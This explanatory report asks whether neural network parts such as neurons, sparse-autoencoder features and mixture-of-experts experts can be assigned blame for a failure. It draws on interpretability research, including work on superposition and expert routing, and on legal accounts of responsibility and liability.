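# Do the components of neural networks correspond to units of responsibility?

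## Components, functions and the kinds of responsibility

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers still build these networks from named parts, such as layers, attention heads and experts, somewhat as they build a car from pumps, hoses and valves. If a chatbot that runs on such a network wrongly says that two medicines are safe to take together, can an investigator name the part that failed?

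With a car, the answer is often yes. Many hydraulic brake systems have a proportioning valve, which limits the pressure on the rear brakes in a hard stop so that the rear wheels do not lock before the front ones. If a car spins while braking, an investigator can remove the valve, test it on a bench and find that it lets too much pressure through. The investigator can then look up its manufacturer, and a mechanic can replace it. It is much less clear how any of these steps would work for the chatbot. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, researchers understand the arithmetic of a trained network exactly, down to each neuron, but not why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see. Failures are therefore hard to diagnose and fix.

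### The parts of a transformer

Most chatbots run on a transformer, a type of network that handles text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The network turns every token into a list of numbers, its hidden state, and sends the hidden states through a stack of layers. A layer does not overwrite the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it to what is already there, so the hidden state works as a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. For a single token, and leaving out some rescaling steps,

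$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state on entering layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the update from that layer's attention heads and $m_\ell$ is the update from its feed-forward block. Attention heads move information from some tokens to others, and each attention layer has several of them. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and, in the simplest designs, outputs zero if the sum is negative. After the last layer the network converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

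Some models replace the single feed-forward block with many alternative ones, called experts, and add a router, a small learned function that chooses a few experts for each token. Despite the name, the design does not guarantee that experts specialise, and researchers dispute what, if anything, they specialise in. Larger systems also have agent modules, which are whole language models that have their own instructions and tools and pass text to one another. One might plan a task, another search the web, and another check the result.

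In the formula, the final hidden state is a sum of updates, but the updates are not independent, because each part computes its own from the total so far. If layer 3 adds something different, layer 4 and everything after it receive a different input. This complicates any attempt to read off from the sum how much each part contributed.

Researchers can test a component by ablation. They switch it off, or replace its output with something uninformative such as its average, and see how the network's answer changes. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) review this family of methods in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* and point out that a "component" can be almost any part of the network, from a neuron or a head to a layer or a whole subnetwork. An ablation gives a score for whichever part the researcher picked, but the score alone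 does not show that the part was a sensible one to pick.

Ablating parts one at a time can also mislead. If two attention heads both supply the fact that the two medicines interact, the answer stays the same when either head is switched off and fails only when both are. One remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a part's effect over every combination of the other parts. With $m$ parts there are $2^m$ combinations, so in practice researchers can only approximate it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, warn that redundant pathways can make something the network uses look dispensable. They also warn that an intervention can change the answer through a route that was dormant until the researcher interfered, so that the experiment appears to confirm a wrong explanation.

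### Why neurons make poor units

The neuron is the smallest named part of a network, but a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic found a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. In an older image-recognition network, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and would call a neuron monosemantic if it responded to one recognisable thing. If a neuron like the one Anthropic found were highly active during the bad medical answer, naming it would explain almost nothing, and silencing it might make the model worse at Korean.

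The leading explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. A feature, here, is a pattern of activity across many neurons that stands for one recognisable thing. Geometrically it is a direction in the space of possible activity. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in a network small enough to draw. They trained it to squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover them:

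$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

The list $x$ gives the strength of each of the five features, $h$ is the pair of stored numbers, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The network kept only the two most important features when features were usually present, but stored extra features as overlapping directions when each feature was usually absent.

This arrangement causes interference. Five arrows of length one, spread evenly around a circle, are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its neighbours. A negative $b$ can cancel this false signal. If all the features are rare, two neighbours seldom occur together, so the network gains three features and loses little. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones. If it does carry over, there is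 no reason to expect a neuron to have a single function.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to build networks without superposition, even letting only one neuron fire at a time. That constraint removes superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which a network has one neuron, either on or off, and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can give the correct token full probability a quarter of the time and must otherwise split its probability among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training to reduce the loss therefore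 favours the neuron with two meanings. On this account, the ambiguity comes from the way developers train language models, and a shortage of neurons only makes it worse.

Looking at larger parts does not obviously help. In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) conclude that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers. Heads can be polysemantic too, and a single layer seems too coarse a unit, partly because some representations may be spread over several layers.

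### Features as a replacement

Bricken and colleagues proposed to take the features themselves as the units. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that learns to split a layer's activity into features. If $x$ is the activity of the layer's neurons on some token, the SAE learns to write it as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction and also penalises activity in the features, so only a few of them end up active on any one token. From a layer of 512 neurons, one run produced 4,096 features, including some for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements.

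The case for these units is fairly strong, though limited. A human rater scored features as far more interpretable than neurons, without knowing which was which. Manually increasing a feature's activation also changed the model's output in predictable ways. Such a feature has a trigger one can describe and an effect that fits the description, and an investigator could check whether it was active when the model gave the wrong medical answer.

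Bricken and colleagues left open whether features are the network's real parts. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons, so they chose the number of "parts". *DECODE* (2026) reports that SAEs are still the most widely adopted way of splitting up a language model's internals, but it also describes pairs of features that divide up, say, mathematical terms along a boundary with no discernible meaning. An investigator who blamed one feature of such a pair and cleared the other would be relying on a distinction produced by an accident of the SAE's training.

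The results are more worrying in tests where the right answer is known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial data with 3,200 true features. Three of them accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the data, normally a decent result, but recovered almost none of the features; one found 3. The fourth recovered 99.9% of the features in the simplest setting, but only 43% once some features were more common than others. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs on real language models and found that the features with the largest share of activity were systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. Someone searching for the cause of a bad answer is most likely to find those features.

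Splitting a network's activity into features also loses some of it. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced part of GPT-4's activity with a 16-million-feature SAE's reconstruction of it. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The activity the SAE missed therefore contributed a good deal to the model's performance, and a fault could lie there as easily as anywhere else.

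Lamsiyah and colleagues, in a survey of 138 studies, note that a feature can still be useful for steering a model even after the explanation of its mechanism has failed. But no designer specified the feature, and the case for counting it as a part of the network at all depends on experiments of this kind.

### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose an investigator could nevertheless trace the bad medical answer to a certain attention head. In what sense would the head be responsible for it? The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished several senses of the word with a story about a sea captain, which Karin Boxer discusses in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard because that was his job. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it, and the courts held him responsible in both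 criminal and civil proceedings. The captain maintained that the winter storms were responsible, which makes sense as a claim about causes, even though a storm can't be held legally responsible.

Causal responsibility is the share that something had in bringing about an outcome. It implies no blame, so the storm might have it. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, suggest testing for it by asking whether the thing was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The test correctly counts each of the two redundant heads as a cause. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, but each is necessary to a set that would have been sufficient without the other. However, the test also counts many other things as causes. The valve was a cause of the spin, but so were the wet road and the driver's foot, and in a transformer nearly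 every layer adds something to the total that produces the answer. An investigator therefore needs more than this test to single out a failed part.

Responsibility by role covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Hart had in mind people who hold a place in an organisation. Porter and colleagues extend the idea to AI systems, which they say can have tasks but no moral or legal duties. A brake valve has a role in the same limited sense, because an engineer gave it a task. A component is faulty when it departs from its task, so a valve that lets full pressure through is faulty because it was there to hold pressure back. Designers choose how many attention heads a network has and where they go, but they usually leave what each head does to training. Without an account of what a head was for, an investigator can describe its behaviour but has no standard for calling it a malfunction.

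Much of the literature uses the definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which describes accountability as a relation between an actor (a person or an organisation) and a forum (such as a court, a parliament or an audit office). The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A company that published every number inside its model would be transparent, but it would be accountable only if some forum could make it explain those numbers and act on a poor explanation.

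Some researchers have tried to extend this relation to machines. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, asks what it would take for an AI system itself to be accountable, and finds that in too many cases people cannot question today's systems, let alone sanction them. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, treat a model as a "proxy actor" and audit the reasons it generates for its choices, but stress that this is a methodological device and not a claim that the model is a moral agent. Both proposals concern whole systems that produce text, and they offer little for the parts inside. An attention head outputs a list of numbers, and nobody can question it or make it bear a consequence.

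Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm, is narrower still. The law places it on persons, including companies. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, started from the premise that AI has no legal personality. It follows, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons's report on the draft statement, that people and businesses may be liable for harm linked to AI but the AI system itself cannot be. The final statement, published by August 2026, left the group's position largely unchanged, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

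Liability does not always require a causal contribution, either. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that the law can hold someone vicariously responsible without one. The familiar case is an employer who pays for an employee's negligence. A court may therefore be able to decide who pays without determining which part failed.

### Four conditions for a unit of responsibility

A brake valve can cause a failure and have a function, but only people and organisations can be accountable or liable. So calling a component a unit of responsibility can only mean that investigators can assign a failure to it, and that doing so leads them to somebody who can answer for it. The four conditions below are this report's working test for that, and no statute or engineering standard sets them out in this form.

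1. Statable function. Someone can say what the component does, and the statement holds across inputs. The valve limits rear brake pressure in a hard stop, on a wet road or a dry one, whoever is driving.
2. Separable contribution. Investigators can measure what the component did apart from what the others did. On the bench they feed the valve a known pressure and read what comes out, with no need for the rest of the car.
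3. Independent repair. Someone can fix, replace or remove the component without unpredictable changes elsewhere. A new valve alters the pressure at the rear wheels and whatever follows from that pressure. It does not alter the steering or the headlights.
4. Answerable party. Some person or organisation made the component or controls it. The valve has a manufacturer, and a garage fitted it.

These conditions are best treated as matters of degree, since even a car does not fully meet them. Whether a bad valve leads to a spin also depends on the tyres, the road and the speed, so the valve's contribution is not perfectly separable, and removing the valve would change how the car brakes. But the valve connects to the rest of the car through only a few pipes and fittings, and engineers know what passes through them. The parts of a transformer connect through the residual stream, where every later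 layer can use anything an earlier one added. Nobody decided in advance which layers would depend on which, so researchers have to find the dependencies by experiment.

A component can also meet some of the conditions and fail others. The neuron that is active for citations and Korean text fails the first badly and probably the third, but it meets the fourth, since the company that trained the network made that neuron along with all the others. The fourth condition is therefore of little use for distinguishing components inside a single network, because the same party is answerable whichever neuron, head or layer is at fault. Agent modules are different. If one firm supplies the model that plans and another supplies the model that searches, identifying the module at fault helps an investigator identify the answerable firm.

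## How mixture-of-experts models choose an expert

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has a router and experts, and an engineer can record which experts it uses for each token. Someone investigating the bad medical answer could therefore list the experts used to produce it, which might include expert 37 in layer 7. That entry is useful only if someone can say what sort of token expert 37 receives. The first condition, a statable function, also requires someone to say what the expert does with those tokens.

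### The router's arithmetic

A router is a grid of numbers with one row for each expert. To score an expert, it multiplies each number in that expert's row by the matching number in the token's hidden state and adds up the results. The $k$ experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds their outputs together, with more weight on the higher scorers:

$$g = Ph, \qquad S = \text{the } k \text{ experts with the highest scores in } g, \qquad y = \sum_{e \in S} w_e\,F_e(h)$$

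Here $h$ is the hidden state, $P$ is the router's grid, $g$ is the list of scores, $F_e(h)$ is the output of expert $e$, and $w_e$ is its weight. Each layer has its own router and experts, so expert 37 in layer 7 is unrelated to expert 37 in layer 8.

Developers use this design mainly because it saves computation. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024) describes Mixtral, a model that stores 47 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) but uses only 13 billion of them on any one token, because each layer picks two of its eight experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b picks 4 of 32, and OLMoE, an open research model, picks 8 of 64.

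In a toy example of what the router responds to, each hidden state contains only two numbers, and the layer sends each token to one of three experts. The experts' rows are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1). The hidden states below are invented.

| Token | Hidden state | Score, expert 1 | Score, expert 2 | Score, expert 3 | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "200" in "200 mg of ibuprofen" | (0.9, 0.4) | 1.8 | 0.8 | −1.3 | Expert 1 |
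| "200" in "200 g of flour" | (0.8, 0.5) | 1.6 | 1.0 | −1.3 | Expert 1 |
| "ibuprofen" in "200 mg of ibuprofen" | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.4 | 1.8 | −1.1 | Expert 2 |
| A closing bracket in a computer program | (3.0, 0.3) | 6.0 | 0.6 | −3.3 | Expert 1 |

The two 200s have nearly the same hidden state and go to the same expert, although one concerns medicine and the other baking. The drug name goes to a different expert, although it comes from the same phrase as the first 200. The calculation doesn't refer to subjects, so a subject can affect routing only if earlier layers have given its tokens similar hidden states. Two tokens that share an expert also need not have much in common, since the bracket goes to expert 1 even though its hidden state is far from those of the other tokens sent there.

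Tokens with similar vectors do not always go to the same expert. A token at (0.70, 0.69) scores 1.40 for expert 1 and 1.38 for expert 2, but moving it slightly, to (0.69, 0.70), gives expert 2 the higher score.

### The dispute over subjects

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether real routers sort tokens by subject. Jiang and colleagues looked for experts in mathematics, biology or philosophy in Mixtral and found no obvious pattern. The router distributed arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers among the experts in very similar proportions. *OpenMoE* (2024) traced routing to the identity of the token. The fragment "ed" went to the same few experts whatever word it ended, and one expert seemed to specialise in code and mathematics mostly because it received equals signs and line breaks. *OLMoE* (2024) then reported strong preferences for specialised text, including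 an expert in the first layer that received nearly every token from arXiv papers. It suggested that Mixtral was unusual because its experts had all started from the same pretrained network. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) says that DeepSeek-V3's developers also reported differences between domains.

### Similar hidden states, similar experts

Wang and colleagues set subjects aside and ask how far apart the scores of two tokens can be. In the toy case, the hidden states of the two 200s are 0.14 apart, and this particular router can stretch a distance by a factor of at most $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$. Their lists of scores can therefore differ by at most 0.35 (the actual difference is 0.28). The general version is

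$$\lVert Ph_i - Ph_j \rVert \;\le\; \lVert P\Pi \rVert \, \lVert \Pi(h_i - h_j) \rVert \;+\; \lVert P(I-\Pi)(h_i - h_j) \rVert$$

where $\Pi$ keeps the directions in which the hidden states of real text vary most and drops the others. If the directions it keeps account for nearly all the variation, the last term is negligible. Wang and colleagues confirmed this for one model, DeepSeek V2 Lite, when they kept 1,200 directions.

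They then compared pairs of tokens from web text in five pretrained models. Tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, but tokens with very different hidden states sometimes did too. This is expected because a router discards most of its input. In OLMoE, the router reduces a hidden state of 2,048 numbers to 64 scores, so the hidden state can change in at least 1,984 independent directions without affecting any score.

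On this account, the domain preferences that *OLMoE* describes are real but originate in the earlier layers, which give arXiv papers and web pages different hidden states. The bound would hold for any matrix, even a random one, so it explains how such preferences can arise but gives little information about their strength. It also makes blame harder to assign, because if a medical token reaches an unsuitable expert, the cause could be the router's weights or any earlier layer that helped shape the hidden state.

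The same account at least partly explains *OpenMoE*'s result. A token's hidden state initially encodes little more than the token's identity and gains context layer by layer. When Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a programming one, the two uses shared many experts in the first layer and fewer in later layers. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) compared pairs of sentences containing the same word. In every model tested, the two occurrences shared fewer experts when the word's sense differed than when it was the same, and this difference was largest in the middle layers.

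*Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026), which also found that context matters most in the middle layers, suggests that *OpenMoE* found no effect of context because its team did not break their results down by layer. Wang and colleagues attribute the finding to insufficient training. Their explanation seems likelier, since *OpenMoE* reports no significant differences across layers.

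### Working backwards from experts to content

If similar content leads to similar experts, an investigator might hope to infer similar content from similar experts. Wang and colleagues tested this with solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions. They fed the solutions to three MoE models and, for each solution, listed the most-used experts that together accounted for 80% of the selections. They measured the overlap between two solutions as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

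The experts chosen for different models' solutions to the same question overlapped by only about 60%, about as much as those chosen for one model's solutions to different questions. The overlap was far higher for repeated attempts by one model at one question. Changing which model wrote the solution therefore altered the choice of experts about as much as changing the question did. An investigator cannot take a difference between two logs as a sign that the model treated the problem differently, because a change in wording alone may have produced it. All 30 questions were competition mathematics, so the result does not show whether mathematics and medicine use different experts.

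The prompt is also a poor guide to which experts a model will use in its answer. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon activated nearly identical experts while the model was reading them. The patterns diverged only as the model wrote its answer to the exam question. Wang and colleagues also removed 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers, keeping the 12 that were most active on a single handwritten paragraph. The model's prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts, but it rose substantially when the text included the model's answers. They suspect that the cause is the stock phrases gpt-oss-20b uses to begin its reasoning, and they saw no comparable effect in a model without reasoning training. Whatever the cause, a log that covers only the user's question could miss the experts that mattered for the answer.

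### Load balancing

Developers also push tokens towards particular experts for reasons that have nothing to do with content. Without some correction, as Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues explain in *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), routers tend to send most tokens to a small group of experts, which wastes the others and makes the model worse. A common remedy is to add a penalty during training:

$$L = E \sum_{e=1}^{E} f_e\,p_e$$

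where $E$ is the number of experts, $f_e$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $e$, and $p_e$ is the average probability that the router gives to that expert. With three experts and perfectly even use, $L = 3 \times 3 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 1$. If every token goes to one expert with full probability, $L = 3$.

The load-balancing penalty's effect on specialisation depends on how much text it covers at once. If it covers a single medical leaflet, it pushes the router to spread that leaflet's tokens over all the experts, so no expert can specialise in medicine. If it covers many different texts, the router can send medical tokens to the same expert and tokens on other subjects to the other experts. Many public training frameworks balance only over the text on one device, which in large training runs is often a single sequence.

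Falke and colleagues measured the effect with Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, so that they knew which tokens belonged together. They trained 98 small models with different balancing settings. Balancing over more sequences gave better combinations of specialisation and even use of experts, and the choice of balancing method mattered much less. In a model 35 times larger, trained on ordinary data, balancing over more sequences also improved predictions, most of all on specialised text such as mathematics.

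Wang and colleagues propose a mechanism for this. They write each hidden state as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is the part shared by all the tokens being considered. In a simplified model of training, the balancing penalty is near its minimum only if $P\mu$ is almost the same for every expert. The shared part then changes every expert's score by almost the same amount, so it has almost no influence on which experts are chosen. In a batch made up entirely of medical text, whatever marks the text as medical belongs to $\mu$, so the penalty trains the router to ignore it.

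Two real models provide some evidence for this. The router of gpt-oss-20b, whose training included a balancing penalty, suppresses the shared direction. The router of Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced the load by other means, shows no sign of doing so. But the two models' developers also used different optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the parameters), so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

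### Several unrelated kinds of input

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give another reason why experts are hard to describe. Text contains far more narrow topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. Under what they call the domain specialisation hypothesis, each expert handles related ones. Anatomy, diseases and medical procedures might all go to the same expert, which could fairly be called the medical expert. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, named after superposition, each expert handles a collection of unrelated topics and constructions.

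They give two reasons to expect the superposed kind. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, much as rare features can share neurons. Second, when developers balance the load across experts over too little text, the load-balancing penalty pushes tokens on the same subject to different experts.

To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders as stand-ins for narrow topics. For each expert, they estimated how much each feature helped to lift the expert's score above the cut-off for selection, and kept the 20 features that best distinguished the tokens sent there. They generated a short description of each feature, sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters, and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into. If an expert had one domain, the count would be 1. If the features landed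 in 50 equal clusters at random, each cluster would have a 49 in 50 chance of being missed by any one feature, and the expected count would be

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

The average was 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, in the deepest layer they tested in each model.

Both figures are roughly two thirds of the way from one domain to chance. A standard of 1 is arguably too strict, because a subject as broad as medicine could fill several of the 50 clusters. But gpt-oss-20b sends every token to 4 of its 32 experts, so each expert would have to cover about $50 \times 4 / 32 \approx 6$ clusters even if the model sorted them perfectly. Eleven is well above that, so the experts still don't seem to specialize in single domains.

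Pure chance does not fit the results well either. Twenty features picked at random would land in about 16.6 clusters, about five more than these did, so an expert's features are more closely related than random ones. This half of the argument is weaker, because the 16.6 figure assumes clusters of equal size and real clusters differ. Random features would share a cluster more often when some clusters are big, which would bring the chance figure closer to what Lasy and colleagues observed.

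For example, expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, chosen at random, receives words for bruises and other injuries, but also code, scientific notation, the last parts of brand names, and words for electronic components such as diodes. If this expert were active during the bad medical answer, an investigator could make it sound relevant by mentioning only the injury words.

Lasy and colleagues also repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b, with about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. Some experts received far more than their share of code or arXiv papers, but in most pairings of expert and source, the expert's share was no larger than the source's size would predict. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, explain how both findings can be true. In six models, they found that the neurons contributing most to particular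 kinds of text, such as mathematics or medicine, were scattered across experts that also process other kinds. Experts with an unusually large share of one domain's neurons still received more of that domain's text, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model.

### How well can anyone describe an expert's input?

The method that gives *RouterInterp* its name turns an expert's features into a written description. To score a description, Lasy and colleagues gave it to another language model along with 100 passages, 15 of which contained a token that had gone to the expert. The model had to pick out those 15. Their score, F1, combines precision $p$ (the share of the chosen passages that are correct) with recall $r$ (the share of the correct passages that the model finds):

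$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

A perfect score is 1, and choosing every passage scores 0.26. The descriptions averaged 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. A method that only looks up the 100 tokens most often sent to the expert averaged 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. In a small check, the scoring model's judgments matched those of human raters about as often as the raters' judgments matched each other.

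The improvement over the token-based method is large, but a description that scores 0.49 is not accurate enough to support a finding of fault. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, precision was 0.47 and recall was 0.64, so more than half of the passages that seemed to match the description contained no token routed to the expert.

The routing is more regular than this suggests. A simple classifier that could use all of a token's active features scored 0.73 in layer 12 of the same model, though on a token-by-token task that is not strictly comparable. In layer 20, its score fell from 0.79 to 0.28 when it was limited to one feature per token. The regularity seems to depend on many features at once, so it is hard to describe in a sentence.

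### Reading the log

*OLMoE* lists "Sunday", "Christmas", "Olympic" and "rugby" among the words for which the model's router most reliably picks expert 37 in layer 7 as its first choice, each at 100%. That figure is the share of the word's uses that went to the expert, and it doesn't show what else the expert received. With an even load, each expert in OLMoE processes one token in eight, and words like these are far less common than that, so most of what expert 37 handles must be something other than calendar and sport words.

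Expert 37's appearance somewhere in a log means very little. A 400-token answer from OLMoE involves 51,200 expert selections (400 tokens, 16 layers, 8 experts each), and with an even load, expert 37 in layer 7 would account for about 50 of them. An investigator would at least need to know which token the expert processed and with what weight.

Small differences in weight can change which experts are chosen, because the lowest-ranked of them are often selected by a narrow margin. When Wang and colleagues reduced hidden states from 2,048 directions to the 1,200 main ones, the top-ranked expert mostly stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked one changed for more than 40% of tokens. If expert 37 was ranked sixth for the word "safe", a trivial change to the question might have replaced it.

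The complete log contains much more information than any single entry. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 experts from 64, and OLMoE makes such a choice in every layer for every token. Wang and colleagues cite security research showing that these patterns can reveal what a user asked. That is a serious privacy problem, but an investigator who already has the conversation learns little from the log, because most of the information in it is about the input.

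An investigator can tell whether a token went to the wrong expert only if there is a right one. Falke and colleagues could define one because they chose the eight languages and built a reference router that assigned each language its own experts. Even then, the reference router worked best when it prescribed experts for only about half of the tokens and left the rest to training.

Nobody assigned expert 37 a subject. In OLMoE, up to about 60% of the router's selections after 1% of pretraining already matched its final ones. Zhou and colleagues found that the neurons inside experts keep reorganising during pretraining even while the experts' overall importance looks stable. The router may therefore have been sending expert 37 much the same tokens before it developed the abilities it ended up with.

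The log is more useful for ruling experts out. If OLMoE used 8 experts in layer 7 for the word "safe", the other 56 contributed nothing to that token in that layer. They might still have affected an earlier token that an attention head then drew on, so the log does not rule them out completely, but it narrows the search considerably. The investigator would then have to find out what the eight experts did with the token. This may be easier to describe than which tokens they receive. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts in deep layers take in tokens from any subject but perform narrow operations on them.

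## What an expert computes

An expert that receives words for bruises, electronic components and the endings of brand names might still perform the same function on all of them. If so, investigators could state that function without a simple description of the expert's input, and check whether the expert performed it correctly when the model wrote the bad medical answer. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee argue that experts generally have such a narrow function. Zhou and colleagues instead found the specialisation in groups of neurons spread across many experts. If that is right, a fault would usually lie in parts of several experts.

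### Looking for clean neurons

Herbst and colleagues began with the neurons inside experts. They asked whether these are less polysemantic than the neurons of a dense model, meaning one whose feed-forward blocks process every token. Their tool was the sparse probe, a simple classifier that tries to detect a concept from only a few neurons. For the concept "superscript" in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, it works like this:

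1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of them superscripts.
2. Run the model and record the activity of every neuron in one expert, using only the tokens that the router sends there.
3. For each neuron $j$, compute $a_j$, the difference between its average activity on superscripts and on other tokens, ignoring the sign. Keep the $k$ neurons with the largest $a_j$.
4. Train the classifier on those $k$ neurons with three quarters of the tokens, and compute its F1 on the rest.

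They repeated this with $k$ from 1 to 64. If one neuron does as well as 64, that neuron is largely dedicated to the concept. If the score rises with $k$, the model spreads the concept over many neurons.

The study covered six MoE models, six dense ones and 58 concepts: parts of speech, elements of LaTeX and computer code, and surface properties such as capital letters. The MoE models scored higher, and the gap was widest at $k = 1$, where their scores were often close to perfect. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses about seven times as many parameters per token, so the advantage does not come from using more parameters at once. Scores tended to rise as models used a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral, which uses 2 of its 8 experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128.

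The design favours MoE models, though. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues kept only the best probe, chosen from 32 layers in OLMo-7B but from 1,024 experts in OLMoE. Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result, especially when there are many candidates and few test tokens. With even routing, each OLMoE expert would receive about 625 of the 5,000 tokens, so its probe would be tested on about 156, compared with 1,250 for a probe in OLMo-7B.

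To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that every probe in every model had a true accuracy of 80%, and that the winner was the one with the highest test score. By luck alone, the winner would score about 82% in OLMo-7B, 86% in Mixtral, 90% in OLMoE and 95% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Herbst and colleagues attribute the same trend to sparser routing. Luck is unlikely to explain all of the trend they found, since they describe near-perfect MoE scores on concepts that dense models barely represent, but it may explain some of it.

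Using only routed tokens can also inflate an expert's score. The tokens are balanced before the router sorts them, but not necessarily afterwards. If 95% of the tokens that reach an expert are nouns, a probe that labels every token a noun gets an F1 of 0.97 without using any information from the neurons.

Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that they were measuring an upper bound. With 58 concepts there can be at most 58 winning experts for a given $k$, which is under 6% of the experts in OLMoE. The concepts cover only grammar, formatting and code, not medicine. The probes are good evidence that some experts contain clean neurons, but they provide little evidence about a typical expert, or about whichever experts contributed to a false statement about two medicines.

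### Labelling whole experts

Herbst and colleagues reasoned that if an expert's neurons are fairly clean and the router sends it related tokens, one sentence should be able to describe what the whole expert does. They tried to write that sentence for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, roughly 1,100 experts.

To find when an expert matters, they multiplied the router's weight by the length of the expert's output vector, $g\,\lVert E(x)\rVert$, which measures how far the expert moves the hidden state. The weight alone is not enough, because an expert with a high weight can still output almost nothing. They cut 2 million tokens of text into 32-token snippets and kept, for each expert, the 40 snippets in which this product peaked highest. They gave a language model 20 of these, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely,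 and it wrote a label of up to 12 words. They then gave the same model ten more of the 40 snippets and ten from other experts, and it judged which ones fitted the label.

Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and many of those for Qwen3-30B-A3B were above 0.9. Accepting all 20 snippets would score 0.67, so the labels succeeded, but by less than their scores first suggest. Lasy and colleagues got only 0.49 and 0.60 for their descriptions, but they tested passages containing any token the router had sent to the expert. An OLMoE expert with an average load processes about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, so a label can fit the expert's 40 strongest examples and be wrong about nearly all the others.

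One of the labels that failed, for expert 10 in layer 15 of OLMoE, mentioned verbs of "achievement and overcoming", apparently because a few examples contained words like "defeat" and "prevail". Most of the examples had ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call", and the label scored 0.18.

A high score doesn't rule out this kind of mistake. The label for expert 60 in layer 9 described names and places from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African ones, and scored 0.88. Herbst and colleagues looked more closely and concluded that the expert responds to fragments of spelling such as "iy" and "uru", which are common in those names but also occur in "GuruFocus.com". If OLMoE made an error about a Malawian politician, an investigator who trusted the label might wrongly suspect a fault in how the model handles African politics.

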